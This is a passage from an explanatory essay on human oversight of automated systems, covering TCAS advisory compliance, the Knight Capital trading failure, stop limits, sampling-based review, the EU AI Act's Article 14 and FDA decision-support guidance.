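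The 58% isn't an under-reliance rate either, because a pilot can accept an advisory and then respond too slowly or misread which way to go. Radar can't distinguish this from a decision to ignore the advice, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not look into the reasons. Pilots' own reports suggest a smaller problem. An estimate based on a survey covering the five years to 2017 is that pilots don't follow about 11% of advisories, but they may not report or even notice a poor response.

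Lack of practice could explain some of the failures. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for the more demanding advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Training improved compliance in Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response led to full compliance more often, but to much worse compliance for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

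Airbus now offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. With the autopilot on, the pilot acts only to stop it, which turns approval mode into veto mode. This suits a rule that requires the same response almost every time, because a pilot who does nothing still complies. Another Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace, so crews have fewer chances to get one wrong.

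### Why a fixed rule can work in the air

If everyone obeys a rule of always following the machine, they will follow it every time it is wrong, which is 100% over-reliance. The rule makes sense for TCAS partly because the task is narrow. The system only has to keep aircraft apart vertically for about half a minute, and an unnecessary advisory usually leads to nothing worse than a needless change of height. If ignoring a necessary advisory were 1,000 times as bad as following an unnecessary one, pilots should follow every advisory as long as more than about one in 1,000 was necessary.

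The advice is also coordinated between the two aircraft, so a pilot who judges a situation well can still cause a collision by doing something the other crew's advisory doesn't account for. In a letter to member states, ICAO warns that a manoeuvre opposite to the advisory may reduce the vertical separation between the aircraft. Pilots therefore do better to respond predictably than to judge each advisory on its merits.

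The software changes only in tested, numbered versions. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS II version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo as the only collision avoidance systems Europe mandates. Version 7.1 is better than earlier versions at reversing its advice when one crew moves the wrong way, as the Tupolev crew did. TCAS II was therefore imperfect when the BFU recommended always following it, but engineers could study its failures and fix them for every aircraft.

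The same rule would be dangerous where these conditions don't hold. If doctors at the Seoul hospital had followed every medication alert, for example, they would have changed hundreds of sound prescriptions. A single error by a system that recommends missile targets may do irreversible harm. If an AI model's accuracy falls after an unannounced update, a rule based on its old test results can keep people following the model's recommendations long after they should have stopped.

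Even in the air, the rule needs an exception for cases where following the advice would endanger the aircraft, and the BFU included one in its recommendations. Pilots can apply a short list of exceptions learned in training faster than they can decide afresh whether to trust the machine.

### Stopping first and deciding later

Many systems, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop while people think. A *kill switch* stops one machine or one firm's activity, while a trading halt stops trading in one share or a whole market. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. A halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects news or a malfunction, though it doesn't show who is right about prices.

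The US broker Knight Capital needed such a stop on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight's automated router was supposed to process 212 small customer orders, but in 45 minutes it carried out more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed buyers about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

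Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* traces the failure to ordinary mistakes. A technician did not copy new code to one of the router's servers, and no other technician checked. Old code on that server had a feature meant to stop it from sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but someone had moved the feature without retesting it. Investment Executive reports that the firm also failed to act on automated email alerts before the market opened. After it opened, staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working.

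Knight's router acted automatically without an effective outer limit. If Knight had set it to stop when unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 41 seconds, assuming positions grew at a steady rate to their final total of about $6.65 billion. If losses had grown in proportion, the firm would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. The firm could have chosen the limit weeks earlier, so stopping the router would not have required anyone to understand the fault in those 41 seconds.

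The real positions may not have grown steadily. A limit that is too low will also stop legitimate trading on busy days, and staff may respond to repeated false stops by raising the limit or switching it off. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent similarly turned off its permission checks. A good limit therefore has to prevent disaster while rarely interrupting normal work.

Stopping also helps only if there is a safe state to stop in. A train can brake and wait, and a chemical plant can often shut down in a planned sequence. But a driverless car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident, and a broker that stops trading still holds whatever it has bought. Designers have to choose and test a fallback for each situation, because people will depend on it when something else has already failed. In experiments, forced pauses helped people who had something to think about, and someone must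 likewise be ready to investigate a halt before the system restarts.

### Checking a sample afterwards

When a machine acts too often for anyone to check every action, reviewers can examine a random sample later. If a share *f* of its actions are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong action is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| Share of actions that are wrong | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
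|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The chance of finding an error depends much more on the size of the sample than on the number of actions it comes from. A machine that acts once a second performs 86,400 actions a day, but reviewing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% are wrong. At two minutes each, 300 reviews take ten hours, which two people could finish in a working day. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, they need to review about twice as many actions to have the same chance.

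Sampling can also give people the outcome feedback they need to notice when a machine gets worse. This can limit how long a failure lasts, though it can't prevent the early errors. In the earlier example, strong evidence that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 80% required about 33 known outcomes. If reviewers examine 300 cases a day, spread evenly and reviewed promptly, they reach 33 outcomes in about 2.6 hours. In that time the machine performs about 9,500 actions and gets about 1,900 wrong. If the reviewers wait until the next morning, the number of wrong actions could exceed 17,000.

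Random sampling is weakest at catching rare disasters. If a machine performs 86,400 actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it performs about nine dangerous actions a day, but a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any given one of them. Suppose all nine fall within a risky 1% of cases, such as unusually large payments. If reviewers take all 300 from those 864 cases, they will find about three of the nine. They still need to check some random cases from the other 99%, in case some dangerous actions fall there.

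### What the rules ask for

The European Union and the United States both worry about automation bias but handle it differently. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply as appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances.

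Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

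Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to help much by itself, since advice to stay sceptical made little difference in Peters and Scharlau's experiments. Someone who has no time to check a recommendation also gains little from the power to override it. Article 14's requirement for a safe stop may be more useful in fast systems, because one decision to stop can prevent many wrong actions.

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dated 29 January, takes the view that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the user is unlikely to have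 enough time to review that basis. Such software is still legal, but it remains a medical device under FDA oversight.

The FDA's 2022 guidance listed time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which concerns whether software merely supports a professional's judgement. The FDA moved them to the fourth in a revision of 6 January 2026, which the 29 January guidance replaced. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the move did not let time-critical software escape regulation, although many readers thought it did. The fourth criterion fits the reasoning better, since the problem is the lack of time for review.

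Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hadn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples suggest the term covers more than emergencies lasting seconds. The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would oversee a version that predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

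The guidance also claims that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings. The later experiments on time pressure only partly support this. But the FDA's policy doesn't depend on that claim, because a doctor who has no time to examine a recommendation can't check it independently, whether they accept or reject it.

### Blame without control

Critics object that a person with a few seconds to veto a machine may take the blame for its errors without real control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the model of checking, the operator with five seconds could catch 39% of the machine's errors. Blaming that operator for the other 61% would be unfair and would give designers and managers less reason to improve the system.

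How far the objection applies depends on what the person could have done. Under today's rules, an airline pilot has a clear instruction, direct control of the aircraft and usually enough time to act. According to the ICAO letter, pilots remain responsible for the action that will best avert a collision, including when they follow TCAS. That seems reasonable if they are suitably trained. The controller at Überlingen had much less control, since he did not know what TCAS had advised and his managers had left him alone with faulty equipment. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

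Defenders of human oversight can reply that people also control a machine when they decide what it may do, set its limits, review samples of its work and stop it when it gets worse, even if they can't veto each action. Someone at Knight Capital could have limited the router's losses without judging individual trades. Responsibility would then lie mainly with those who had the time and authority to make such choices.

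The reply works only if those people have real power over the system. They need to know how it is performing, and their employer must let them stop it even when stopping is expensive. They also need some idea of what could go wrong within the limits they set. Stopping the system afterwards is too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a missile, so a meaningful limit must stop the machine from taking them until a person has had time to check.
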